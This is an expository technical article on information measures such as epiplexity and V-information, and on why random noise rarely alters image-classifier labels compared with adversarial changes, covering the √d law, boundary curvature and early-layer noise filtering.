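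$$P^*_{Y\mid X} = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{P \text{ within } T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(Y\mid X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of this program is the conditional epiplexity S_T(Y|X), and the expected number of bits it needs to encode the labels is the conditional time-bounded entropy H_T(Y|X). The million bits of noise in a photograph now count only to the extent that they make the label harder to predict. For pictures with encrypted labels, the entropy stays at about 9.97 bits per picture and the epiplexity is close to zero, because no longer program that runs within the time limit would save enough bits to make up for its extra length.

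ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. A program that ignores the photographs and gives every label equal probability needs about 12.8 million bits to encode all the labels. The best program can't have a higher total, so the conditional epiplexity of these labels is at most about 12.8 million bits. By a rough calculation, the noise added to thirteen photographs at σ = 0.1 takes more bits than that to encode.

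Finzi and colleagues also measured the conditional quantities on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule recolours every cell according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly, so both quantities were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving, and epiplexity was high.

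The three rules are equally short, and an observer with enough time could get the exact answer by applying any of them 48 times. The differences come entirely from what a limited observer can predict.

### Measurements on pictures and text

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks instead. Counting the bits in a network's stored weights would overstate the structure it learned. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, which at 32 bits each take up 819 million bits. That is 64 times the limit just calculated for ImageNet's labels, so most of those bits can't be structure that the network learned from the labels.

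Instead, the researchers estimate how much a network learned from how its loss fell during training. In prequential coding, the network predicts each new batch of data before training on it. The total cost of these predictions is enough to encode both the data and the final network. Subtracting what the data would cost under the final network P_M leaves an estimate for the network alone:

$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

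Z_i is the batch at step i, and P_i is the network just before it trains on that batch. On a graph of the loss, the estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. This area is close to zero for white noise, because the loss barely falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss drops at once and then stays flat. It is large only if the network keeps improving for a long time.

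This method is quick but not rigorous, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, because the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound. Their stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on samples that follow a teacher network's predictions. The recipient of the code can generate candidate samples from the student's own predictions, so the code only has to record which one to use. This takes few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree, and the randomness in the data adds almost nothing to the code's length. Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than the prequential method. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger than requential ones, but the two methods tend to rank data sets in the same order.

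The researchers used requential coding to compare web text (OpenWebText), chess games and CIFAR-5M, a collection of small synthetic pictures resembling those in CIFAR-10. They trained networks of up to 160 million parameters within a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Each data set had 5 billion tokens, the small units that a network predicts one after another, according to the paper's text, but 1 billion according to a chart caption.

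The pictures contained the most total information but the least epiplexity. More than 99% of their information was random to these networks, mainly because the networks couldn't predict the exact pixel values. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess, but even in text, epiplexity was only a tiny fraction of the total information.

For larger data sets, they calculated the quantities from published scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, about what it took to train the language model Llama 3 70B, language again had the most epiplexity and pictures the least. These figures rely on extrapolation and the less rigorous prequential method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values.

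In one result relevant to denoising, epiplexity rose significantly when a preprocessing step replaced small parts of each picture with the nearest entries in a learned codebook. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this lets the network focus on larger, more meaningful structures. The step discards exact pixel values, so a limited observer may find more to learn in a picture that has lost some detail. But the comparison held the number of tokens constant, and the same number of tokens may cover more pictures when they are codebook entries rather than pixels, which could account for part of the rise.

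Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) developed the stricter method further in *Requential Coding* and again found far more learnable structure in text than in pictures, even though the pictures had higher entropy. Because the two teams overlap, this better measurement is not an independent check of the claim.

### What the measures leave out

Epiplexity does not depend on a task, so it counts structure that is useless for naming an animal. If all the pictures in a large collection came from one camera, a program could save bits overall by storing the camera's fingerprint once. The fingerprint would count as structure even though it does not help identify the animal in a picture. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

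V-information depends on the task and, sometimes drastically, on the family of models V, so a picture has no single amount of usable information. If V contains only the network that was trained on whole photographs, plus the option of ignoring the picture, the fine detail from the earlier experiment offers practically no usable information. If V instead contains every setting of that network's weights, it includes one that picks the right label 65% of the time. A model that gives that choice a probability of 0.65 and spreads the rest evenly over the other labels would get at least 5.5 bits from the same kind of detail.

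Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits the time a model takes to run but not the time needed to find it, so the best model in the family might be one that no feasible amount of training would produce. Their own measure sets a single limit for both times.

All these estimates come from trained networks. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information from N examples approaches the true value, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the family isn't too complex. But the proof assumes that training finds the best model for those examples, and gradient descent on a neural network isn't guaranteed to find it. Estimates of epiplexity have the same weakness, since they cover one network design and a limited set of training settings. A low estimate shows that the networks tried extracted little information, and a different design might extract more.

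Other papers from 2026 mostly apply epiplexity, and their reservations are about how to measure it. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applied the prequential estimate to data that models generate for their own training, in small experiments that it calls "diagnostic rather than exhaustive". *Compositional Objectives* (2026) applied epiplexity to image representations, where the existing estimates were difficult to use. Training a network directly to increase epiplexity would require an estimate that takes little computation for each batch and indicates how to adjust each weight, and neither coding method naturally provides one.

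## Why a random change barely moves the output

How far random noise moves a network's scores depends on how much of the noise points towards the decision boundary. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, hardly any of it does. Measures of information don't describe this movement, so they don't rule out that noise independent of the label can still change the label a network returns.

### White noise along one direction

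The simplest classifier to analyse is a linear one with two labels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + b = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b.$$

A linear classifier's decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is flat and perpendicular to the weight vector w. The shortest path from an image x to the boundary is therefore parallel to w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖.

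White noise N changes the score by w · N, the sum of the terms wᵢNᵢ. Each term has mean zero and variance σ²wᵢ². The variances of independent terms add up, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot N) = \sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2 = \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

and the score changes by a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ converts this into a distance towards the boundary, with a standard deviation of σ. The dimension d has dropped out, although the total length of the noise, σ√d, still grows with it.

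Suppose a photograph is at distance 1 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of 38.8, but almost all of it is parallel to the boundary, and its component towards or away from the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Crossing the boundary would take a draw ten standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 10²³ tries. An adversarial change of length 1 always reaches the boundary because it points directly towards it, along w.

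A distance of 1 is generous, however. When Rusak and colleagues searched for harmful changes of length at most 0.12, ResNet-50's accuracy fell below half, so 0.1 is a more typical distance. The same calculation gives the chance of crossing a single flat boundary at other distances:

| Distance to the boundary | In standard deviations, at σ = 0.1 | Noisy copies that cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 31% |
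| 0.1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 1 | 10 | about 1 in 10²³ |

Even when the boundary is only 0.1 away, noise 388 times as long as the shortest change that alters the label alters it only about one time in six. The panda photograph that Ford and colleagues tested allows a rough check. If a flat boundary were crossed by 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08, it would lie 3.09 standard deviations from the photograph, a distance of 0.25. Their search found the "miniature poodle" boundary at a distance of 0.189.

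The calculation assumes a single flat boundary. Noise is as likely to move a photograph away from that boundary as towards it, so it can never carry more than half of the noisy copies across. Real classifiers can lose more than half of their correct labels under strong noise, because an ImageNet photograph has 999 wrong labels, each of which may have its own boundary, and those boundaries can curve.

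### The √d law

Fawzi and colleagues proved how random and adversarial changes compare, and they covered the cases in between as well. Their theorem starts from a random subspace S, the set of all changes that one can make by combining m random directions. Let r* be the smallest change of any kind that alters the label, and r*_S the smallest one within S. With m = 1, S is a single random direction, and with m = d, it contains every possible change. For a linear classifier with L labels,

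$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\lVert r^*\rVert \;\le\; \lVert r^*_S\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\lVert r^*\rVert$$

with a probability of more than 1 − 2(L+1)δ. Here δ is a small number that the user of the theorem picks, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are factors that depend only on m and δ and approach 1 as m grows.

The proof for two labels starts from the fact that a change within S can affect the score only through w_S, the part of w that lies in S. The shortest path to the boundary within S therefore has length |f(x)|/‖w_S‖, which is ‖w‖/‖w_S‖ times the length of the shortest path overall. If d perpendicular directions are chosen at random, each accounts on average for 1/d of the squared length of w. S covers m of these directions, so ‖w_S‖² is close to (m/d)‖w‖², and the ratio is close to √(d/m).

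In a single random direction, the noise needed to change the label is about √d times the adversarial length, or 388 times for a 224 by 224 photograph. This ratio varies a great deal between directions, and some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. With two labels and a flat boundary, the middle 90% of random directions need between about 200 and 6,200 times the adversarial length.

The theorem gives much tighter bounds when more directions are available. If m is 1% of d, or 1,505 directions, then √(d/m) = 10. For 1,000 labels and δ = 0.00001, the required change is between 9.2 and 11.0 times as long as the adversarial one, with a probability of at least 98%. If the nearest boundary is 0.1 away, someone limited to a random 1% of the directions can still reach a boundary with a change of length about 1. Spread over the whole photograph, that is less than one grey level per pixel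 value. A classifier that tolerates random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to changes that are almost entirely random, if someone chooses the best of them.

Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with words. They allowed only changes made by adding up shifted and resized copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which gave them about one direction for every 228 dimensions of the input. An imperceptible combination of these words made a network label a photograph "Pineapple". The researchers acknowledge that the words do not form a random subspace, but the outcome was much as the theorem suggests.

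### How flat the boundary has to be

Neural networks are not linear, so the boundary between two labels can curve. To measure this, Fawzi and colleagues find, at each point of the boundary, the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R.

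Curvature matters because noise travels so far sideways. A boundary with curvature κ departs from a flat one by about κs²/2 at a sideways distance s. Write r for the distance to the nearest boundary point. A change within S has to travel about r√(d/m) to get across, mostly sideways, so by then the boundary may have shifted by κr²d/(2m). The flat calculation still holds if this shift is small compared with r, which requires κr to be much smaller than 2m/d. The exact condition in the theorem for curved boundaries is

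$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

If every label whose boundary is close enough to matter meets this condition, the √(d/m) law still holds with slightly looser constants, 0.875 for the lower bound and 1.45 for the upper.

This condition is extremely strict for a single random direction. With r = 0.1, the radius of curvature would have to be at least 75,000, while the whole space of pictures is only 388 across. When m is 1% of d, a radius of about 60 is enough.

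This condition is sufficient, but probably much stricter than white noise requires. κ is the curvature of the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, in any direction. White noise spreads over all directions, so bends towards the photograph and bends away from it partly cancel. If the boundary is gently curved, the noise in effect shifts it by the average curvature over all sideways directions times half the squared length of the noise. Even a slight bend can therefore matter if it is consistent across directions. At σ = 0.1, an average curvature of about 0.00013 towards the photograph would use up a margin of 0.1.

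### Tests on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four trained networks. Two were versions of LeNet, a small early convolutional network, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other on CIFAR-10. The others, VGG-F and VGG-19, were larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 samples, they searched for the smallest harmful change overall and the smallest one in a random subspace. They divided the ratio of the two lengths by √(d/m), so a perfect match with the law would give 1.

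| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages run from 1.00 to 1.10, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. The fit is surprisingly close for networks that are far from linear. It supports the assumption of low curvature only indirectly, because the researchers did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. A boundary whose bends cancelled out could give the same averages.

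They drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the adversarial direction and a random one. The boundary looked nearly straight in these slices except where the regions of two wrong labels met. When they estimated κ from the bends in these slices, the condition held for m as small as 0.1% of d. A few slices can easily miss the sharpest bend, so this is at most weak evidence that the condition holds.

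The smallest subspaces in the table still have about 1,500 dimensions for the ImageNet networks, so we can learn little from them about a single random direction. We can learn more from the ResNet-50 results of Rusak and colleagues, where the median noise length of 39.0 is more than 325 times the median adversarial change, which was below 0.12. That ratio is close to the predicted order of √d = 388.

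### Other kinds of noise

The law also holds for many kinds of noise that aren't white. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, start with a type of noise and ask how strong it has to be before a given fraction of noisy copies lose their label. For Gaussian noise whose values may differ in strength or depend on one another, described by a covariance matrix Σ, the variance along w is wᵀΣw. If Σ has a total variance of 1, the required strength is

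$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert \sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\rVert}$$

times the adversarial distance, up to a constant that depends on the chosen fraction. White noise puts 1/d of its variance in every direction, which makes this factor √d. If all the variance lay along w, the factor would be 1 and the noise would be as harmful as an adversarial change. High dimension therefore protects a classifier only when the noise is spread over many directions, which patterned noise may not be.

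Franceschi and colleagues also cover salt-and-pepper noise, which changes a few pixels a lot, and noise that changes every value by up to a fixed amount. The factor is again of order √d for a typical w, with an additional logarithmic term for salt-and-pepper noise. The factor can be different for an unusual w. For example, a classifier that depended on only one pixel value would get no protection from the other 150,527 if each value could change by up to the same amount.

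Their condition on the boundary is easier to meet than a limit on κ. Near its closest point to the photograph, the boundary only has to lie between two parallel flat surfaces, and it may have corners there, as the boundaries of most networks do. To test their predictions, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They fitted one constant, 0.72, to its results and then used the same constant for VGG-19, a 19-layer network, on 200 ImageNet photographs. The predictions were accurate for every type of uniform noise they tried, even though the constant came from a linear classifier of digits.

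The theory also predicts how coarsely one can round a photograph's pixel values before VGG-19 changes its label, if the rounding errors behave like random noise. Franceschi and colleagues checked this on 8,000 photographs and found that most kept their label when rounded to 3 bits per value instead of the usual 8.

The prediction fit less well when noise was added only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs. VGG-19 sometimes tolerated more of this noise than the predicted upper limit, mainly in photographs with many white pixels. White areas are often background, so the noise may have missed the directions that affect the network's output. The √d law assumes that w points in a random direction, which isn't quite true of a trained network.

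### Why random tests miss nearby boundaries

A tester who only tries random noise may conclude that a classifier is stable when a boundary lies very close to nearly every photograph. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this the paradox of apparent stability. They consider a flat boundary at distance ε and random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the picture. The probability that one of these changes crosses the boundary is at most

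$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 38.8, this gives about 10⁻²², which agrees with the ten-sigma calculation above. If δ is fixed, the probability falls exponentially as the dimension rises. If the noise level σ is fixed instead, δ grows as σ√d and the bound settles at ½ exp(−ε²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on the dimension. Extra pixels therefore don't make a classifier more robust to noise of a given σ unless they also move the boundary farther away.

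Sutton and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on 20,480 ImageNet photographs. They looked for harmful changes by following the direction that increased the loss fastest, and found one for 94.2% of the photographs that ResNet-50 labelled correctly and 97.07% of those that VGG-19 labelled correctly. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable photographs, making every change ten times as large as the harmful one. The label changed at least once for only 2.5% of the photographs with ResNet-50 and 1.4% with VGG-19.

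These small figures would be even smaller if the boundary were a single flat surface. For a random change ten times the adversarial length, a flat boundary would be 38.8 standard deviations away, and no photograph should change label. The discrepancy is larger on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have only 3,072 values. The researchers trained a separate network for each pair of classes. In a typical pair, about 41% of the vulnerable test photographs changed label at least once, while the formula for a flat boundary gives about 0.003%.

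The search method probably explains much of this. It tried only one direction per photograph, so the true boundary may have been much closer than the search found. For one photograph of a cat, the search altered the label with a change of length 1.94, and random changes of length 19.41 altered it in 83 of 2,000 tries. A flat boundary would have to be about 0.6 away to give that rate. Bends in the boundary and additional boundaries could also contribute, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

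A second model in the paper shows that the paradox depends on a gap between the classes. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball, separated by a flat boundary. In high dimensions, nearly all points in each half lie close to the boundary, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the dimension. The component of a random change perpendicular to the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so random changes of a fixed length alter about the same share of labels in any high dimension. If a fixed gap separates the halves, that share falls exponentially towards zero as the dimension grows.

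Training a network with random noise does not always make it more resistant to adversarial changes. Sutton and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with strong noise, up to ±1 per pixel value, and test accuracy at telling aeroplanes from cars fell from 96% to 84%. The share of correctly labelled photographs vulnerable to their search for adversarial changes fell from 87% to 74% for aeroplanes against cars, but rose from 86% to 99% for cars against birds.

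### Newer measurements of the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements of curvature in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and two network designs, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70. For each photograph, they searched for the shortest harmful change, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. For 50 of the photographs, they also computed how sharply the boundary bends along different directions.

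The boundary was much less curved in random subspaces than in the adversarial ones, as the √d law requires, but it was also close to the photographs in many directions. For an ordinarily trained network, a change of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions changed the label of every test photograph. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has only nine possible wrong labels, so nine flat boundaries could hardly account for 50 directions in which the boundary is close. Some of the closeness probably comes from the boundary's curvature.

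This may make random noise more harmful than the one-boundary formula suggests. At σ = 0.1, white noise typically has a length of 0.7 within any fixed set of 50 perpendicular directions, so it could reach a boundary that stayed close throughout such a set. However, the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tended to have negative average curvature, meaning that they bend away from the photograph, which should make crossings rarer.

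Training affects the boundary more than the choice between these two designs does. Adversarial training, which adds harmful changes to the training pictures, moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) also reports that standard classifiers have more curved boundaries than adversarially trained ones, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Paiton and colleagues used small pictures and convolutional networks with a smooth nonlinear step in place of the usual one. It is therefore unclear how well their results apply to large current models, especially transformers, which aren't built from convolutional filters.

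### A classifier that has learned nothing

None of these derivations requires a layer that removes noise. Even an untrained linear classifier, which has no layers before its weighted sum, shows the √d gap between random and adversarial changes.

Suppose someone draws the weights of a two-label linear classifier at random and sets the constant so that a uniform mid-grey picture falls on the boundary. If the values in a photograph typically differ from mid-grey by s = 0.25, the photograph lies at a typical distance of 0.25 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves it towards or away from the boundary by a standard deviation of 0.1. Over all random choices of weights, the probability that the label changes is

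$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma}{s} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan 0.4 \approx 12\%.$$

This classifier keeps its label 88% of the time even though its labels mean nothing, so an unchanged label is not enough to show that a network has learned to filter noise. Inception-v3 kept more than 85% of its labels in the pet test by Remez and colleagues, but the two figures are not directly comparable because keeping a label is much harder with 1,000 to choose from.

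A large gap between the random and adversarial changes that a classifier tolerates does not show that it filters out noise. Suppose a linear classifier follows a smoothing layer that reduces noise but preserves the pattern separating two labels. Together they are still a linear classifier, with a smaller ‖w‖ and almost the same score for a clean photograph. The boundary is therefore farther away, and the classifier tolerates larger random and adversarial changes, in the same proportion. The ratio between the two remains about √d with or without the smoothing.

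Other tests are needed to show that a network has learned to filter noise. One is to compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design, measuring at each layer how far noise moves the activations, divided by how far a change of subject moves them. If training produces filtering, the trained network should have the lower ratio. Another test is to check whether the weights of individual filters reduce noise, relative to the pattern they detect, more than random weights would. A third is to add noise at different depths. If the early layers filter noise, noise added to the photograph should do less damage than noise of the same relative strength added to the activations after those layers.

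## How early layers average noise away

Suppose a photograph shows a dark cat on a pale sofa, with brightness jumping by 0.5 where fur meets cloth, and white noise with σ = 0.1 is added to every pixel. The simplest way to find the edge is to subtract one pixel value from its neighbour across the boundary. The edge contributes 0.5 to the difference, and the noise, which is independent in the two pixels, gives it a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.141. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the response to the pattern divided by the standard deviation of the response to noise, is 0.5 / 0.141 ≈ 3.5.

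The filters in the first layer of ResNet-50 cover 7 by 7 pixels, and a filter of that size can raise the ratio to about 16.

### One filter on a noisy edge

A 7 by 7 filter might have weights of −1/21 in its three left columns, zeros in the middle column and +1/21 in its three right columns. There are 21 weights of each sign, so the filter subtracts the average of the 21 values on the left from the average of the 21 on the right. The layer also adds a constant b, the bias, to every response of that filter, but we can set b to zero for now.

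If the right side is the bright one, the step still contributes 0.5. The noise contributes a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, by the same calculation as for a linear classifier's score. The factor ‖w‖, the L2 norm of the weights, is the filter's noise gain. Here it is

$$\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{42 \times \frac{1}{21^2}} \approx 0.31,$$

so the noise in the response has a standard deviation of 0.031, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5/0.031 ≈ 16. With n pixels on each side, the ratio is 0.5√(n/2)/σ, which grows with the square root of n.

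How well a filter detects an edge depends on the ratio of its edge response to the noise in that response. A low noise gain isn't enough, because dividing all the weights by ten would cut both the noise and the edge response to a tenth and leave the ratio unchanged. If s is the pattern with its average brightness removed, then w · s can't exceed ‖w‖‖s‖, so the ratio can't exceed ‖s‖/σ. A filter that reaches this limit has weights proportional to s and is called a matched filter. Our edge filter is matched to the step on the 42 pixels it uses, where s is ±0.25 and ‖s‖ = 0.25 × √42 ≈ 1.62.

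A 7 by 7 filter with random weights would typically get a ratio of about 2.3 for the same step, seven times lower, because a random direction in 49 dimensions captures about 1/√49 of the pattern's length. If the edge is grey, a filter that averages each side and treats red, green and blue alike has 63 values to average per side, which raises the ratio to 28.

### Why neighbouring pixels help

Averaging works here because the pixels on each side of the edge have nearly the same brightness. That is common in photographs, though correlations between pixels fall with distance, as Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012), in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*, point out. If n values each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

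$$v\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

White noise has a correlation ρ of 0 between values, so averaging n of them reduces the variance from v to v/n. When the values are nearly identical, ρ is close to 1 and averaging barely changes the variance.

Suppose that the pixel values of a photograph vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that any two values in a 3 by 3 block have a correlation of 0.9. (In real photographs, the nearer ones are more alike than the farther ones.) At σ = 0.1, averaging the block and subtracting two neighbours have opposite effects:

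| | Variation from the picture | Variation from the noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Average of a 3 by 3 block | 0.24 | 0.033 | 7.2 |
| Difference between two neighbours | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.8 |

Averaging neighboring pixels preserves what they share, which is mostly the image, while subtracting one from another removes that shared part and leaves mostly noise. An edge filter first averages the pixels along the edge and across three columns on each side, then subtracts one side's average from the other's.

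### Bias, rectifier and pooling

A rectifier sets negative responses to zero. In a flat patch of sofa, the edge filter's response is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.031. Half of these responses are positive, and without a bias the rectifier lets them through.

With a bias of −0.1, noise produces a response only when it pushes the weighted sum above 0.1, or 3.24 standard deviations, which happens in only 0.06% of flat patches. In a completely flat picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the filter fits at 47,524 positions, and noise would produce a response at about 28 of them. The true edge still gives a response of about 0.4. The two-pixel difference would need a bias of −0.46 to give no response in as many flat patches, and it would then miss 38% of the edges.

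Engineers were removing small responses in this way long before neural networks became common. Burger and colleagues trace the idea back at least to "coring", a method of the 1970s for cleaning up television pictures. In soft thresholding, a standard version, a program reduces the size of every response by a fixed amount t and sets those smaller than t to zero. Two rectified filters with opposite weights and a bias of −t compute exactly this, if the next layer subtracts one from the other:

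$$\operatorname{soft}_t(r) = \max(r-t,\,0) - \max(-r-t,\,0).$$

Here r is the weighted sum of the first filter. The threshold removes small responses whether they come from noise or a weak edge, so it also deletes real edges with a step below 0.1. It doesn't reduce noise on top of a strong edge, where the response of 0.4 still varies by 0.031 from one noisy copy to the next.

Many networks then pool neighbouring responses, merging each small block into one number. Averaging a 2 by 2 block of the edge filter's responses lowers the standard deviation of the noise by 12%, compared with 50% if the four responses were independent. The reduction is small because neighbouring filter positions overlap. When the filter moves down by one pixel, it still covers six of its seven rows, and the noise in the two responses has a correlation of 0.86.

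ResNet-50 uses max pooling after its first layer, which keeps the largest response in each 3 by 3 block. This would be harmful on raw noise, because the largest of nine independent draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but it does little harm once a threshold has set most of the noise to zero. If each response in a flat area has a 0.06% chance of being above zero, the chance that a block of nine contains any response above zero is at most about 0.5%.

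### The best linear filter for restoring a picture

A filter that works the same way at every position multiplies a wave pattern of spatial frequency f by a factor H(f), called the filter's frequency response. White noise has the same power at every frequency, so the square of the noise gain is the average of |H(f)|² over all frequencies. A filter that passed the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction unchanged and blocked the rest would keep 1/16 of the noise power and have a noise gain of 1/4.

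In photographs, the strength of the wave patterns falls roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, so their power, the square of the strength, falls roughly as 1/f².

Write P_X(f) for the average power of photographs at frequency f, and P_N for the power of the noise. If a filter multiplies that frequency by H, the mean squared error of the restored picture at that frequency is

$$(1-H)^2 P_X(f) + H^2 P_N.$$

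The first term is picture that the filter removes, and the second is noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives the Wiener filter, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener:

$$H(f) = \frac{P_X(f)}{P_X(f)+P_N}.$$

This filter has the lowest mean squared error of any linear filter that treats all positions alike. If the picture's power falls as 1/f², the formula becomes H = 1/(1 + (f/f₀)²), where f₀ is the frequency at which picture and noise have equal power. The filter then keeps 90% of a pattern's amplitude at a third of f₀, half at f₀ and 10% at three times f₀. Doubling σ quadruples the noise power and halves f₀, so the filter averages over a region about twice as wide.

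Thresholding the responses of edge filters, a nonlinear method, can do better than a Wiener filter, which blurs edges and flat areas alike. Thresholding can smooth the flat areas while leaving strong edges sharp.

### Why a classifier may want a different filter

The Wiener filter is designed to recover the whole image, but most of the variation between photographs is irrelevant to a classifier's task. For example, lighting greatly changes the broad patterns of brightness, but these changes do little to help distinguish a cat from a fox.

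Suppose that the average pictures for two labels differ by an amount D(f) at each frequency, and that everything else that varies between photographs has power B(f). A linear classifier that has to tell the labels apart faces both B and the noise as disturbances. Leaving aside the positions of the waves, the square of its signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_f H(f)D(f)\right)^2}{\sum_f H(f)^2\left(B(f)+P_N\right)},$$

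which is greatest when H is proportional to D/(B + P_N). To compare this with the Wiener filter, assume that D is the same small fraction of the picture's strength at every frequency, so that nearly all of the picture's power belongs to B. The best filter is then proportional to √P_X/(P_X + P_N).

| Frequency | Wiener filter | Best filter for the label, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| f₀/10 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
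| f₀/3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| f₀ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3f₀ | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 10f₀ | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The classifier's filter suppresses the broadest patterns, which the Wiener filter keeps almost whole. The edge filter also suppresses them, since its weights add up to zero and it therefore doesn't respond to a uniform change in brightness. But the classifier's filter also keeps relatively more of the fine detail than the Wiener filter does. Without noise, P_N is zero and the best filter is proportional to 1/√P_X, so it grows with f and amplifies the finest detail most. A filter that is ideal for clean photographs may therefore work badly on noisy ones.

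In real images, the evidence for a label isn't spread so evenly, and real classifiers aren't linear. Still, *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (Palacio, Folz and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that supports the distinction between restoring an image and classifying it. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, on about 92 million Flickr photographs. They then placed it in front of an ImageNet classifier with fixed weights and adjusted the rebuilding half to reduce the classifier's loss. They did this separately for five classifiers.

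The noise test added a random number between −s and s to every pixel value. The autoencoder that had learned only to rebuild pictures made the classifiers less accurate under noise than they were without an autoencoder, while the adjusted autoencoders made them more accurate at every noise level. At s = 0.3, a standard deviation of about 0.17, AlexNet's accuracy fell below that of LeNet-5, a much simpler network, but it stayed above LeNet-5's when AlexNet had its own autoencoder in front.

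The adjusted autoencoders for AlexNet and ResNet-50 also added a checkerboard pattern to the pictures, and the one for Inception-v3 turned them yellowish-brown. All the adjusted autoencoders kept less of the original picture, by an estimate of mutual information, than the one trained only to reconstruct it. With its adjusted autoencoder, ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate even on clean photographs, at 74.94% instead of 74.02%.

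Palacio and colleagues did, however, include noise among the random alterations they made to the training pictures in the first stage. If they also did so in the second, the autoencoders may have learned to remove noise because they were trained on it. Either way, a filter in front of the classifier could help only if the classifier's own layers had left some harmful noise in. The autoencoder is itself a large network, so any improvement from adding it doesn't show that a better first layer alone would have been enough.

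### The filters that trained classifiers contain

The first layers of convolutional networks tend to look alike. Earlier research, described in Gavrikov and Keuper's *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022), found that they learn blobs of colour and Gabor filters, whatever the data set or task. A Gabor filter is a patch of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides. A filter with broad stripes averages over many pixels, much like the edge filter above, while one with stripes a single pixel wide responds to fine detail and noise.

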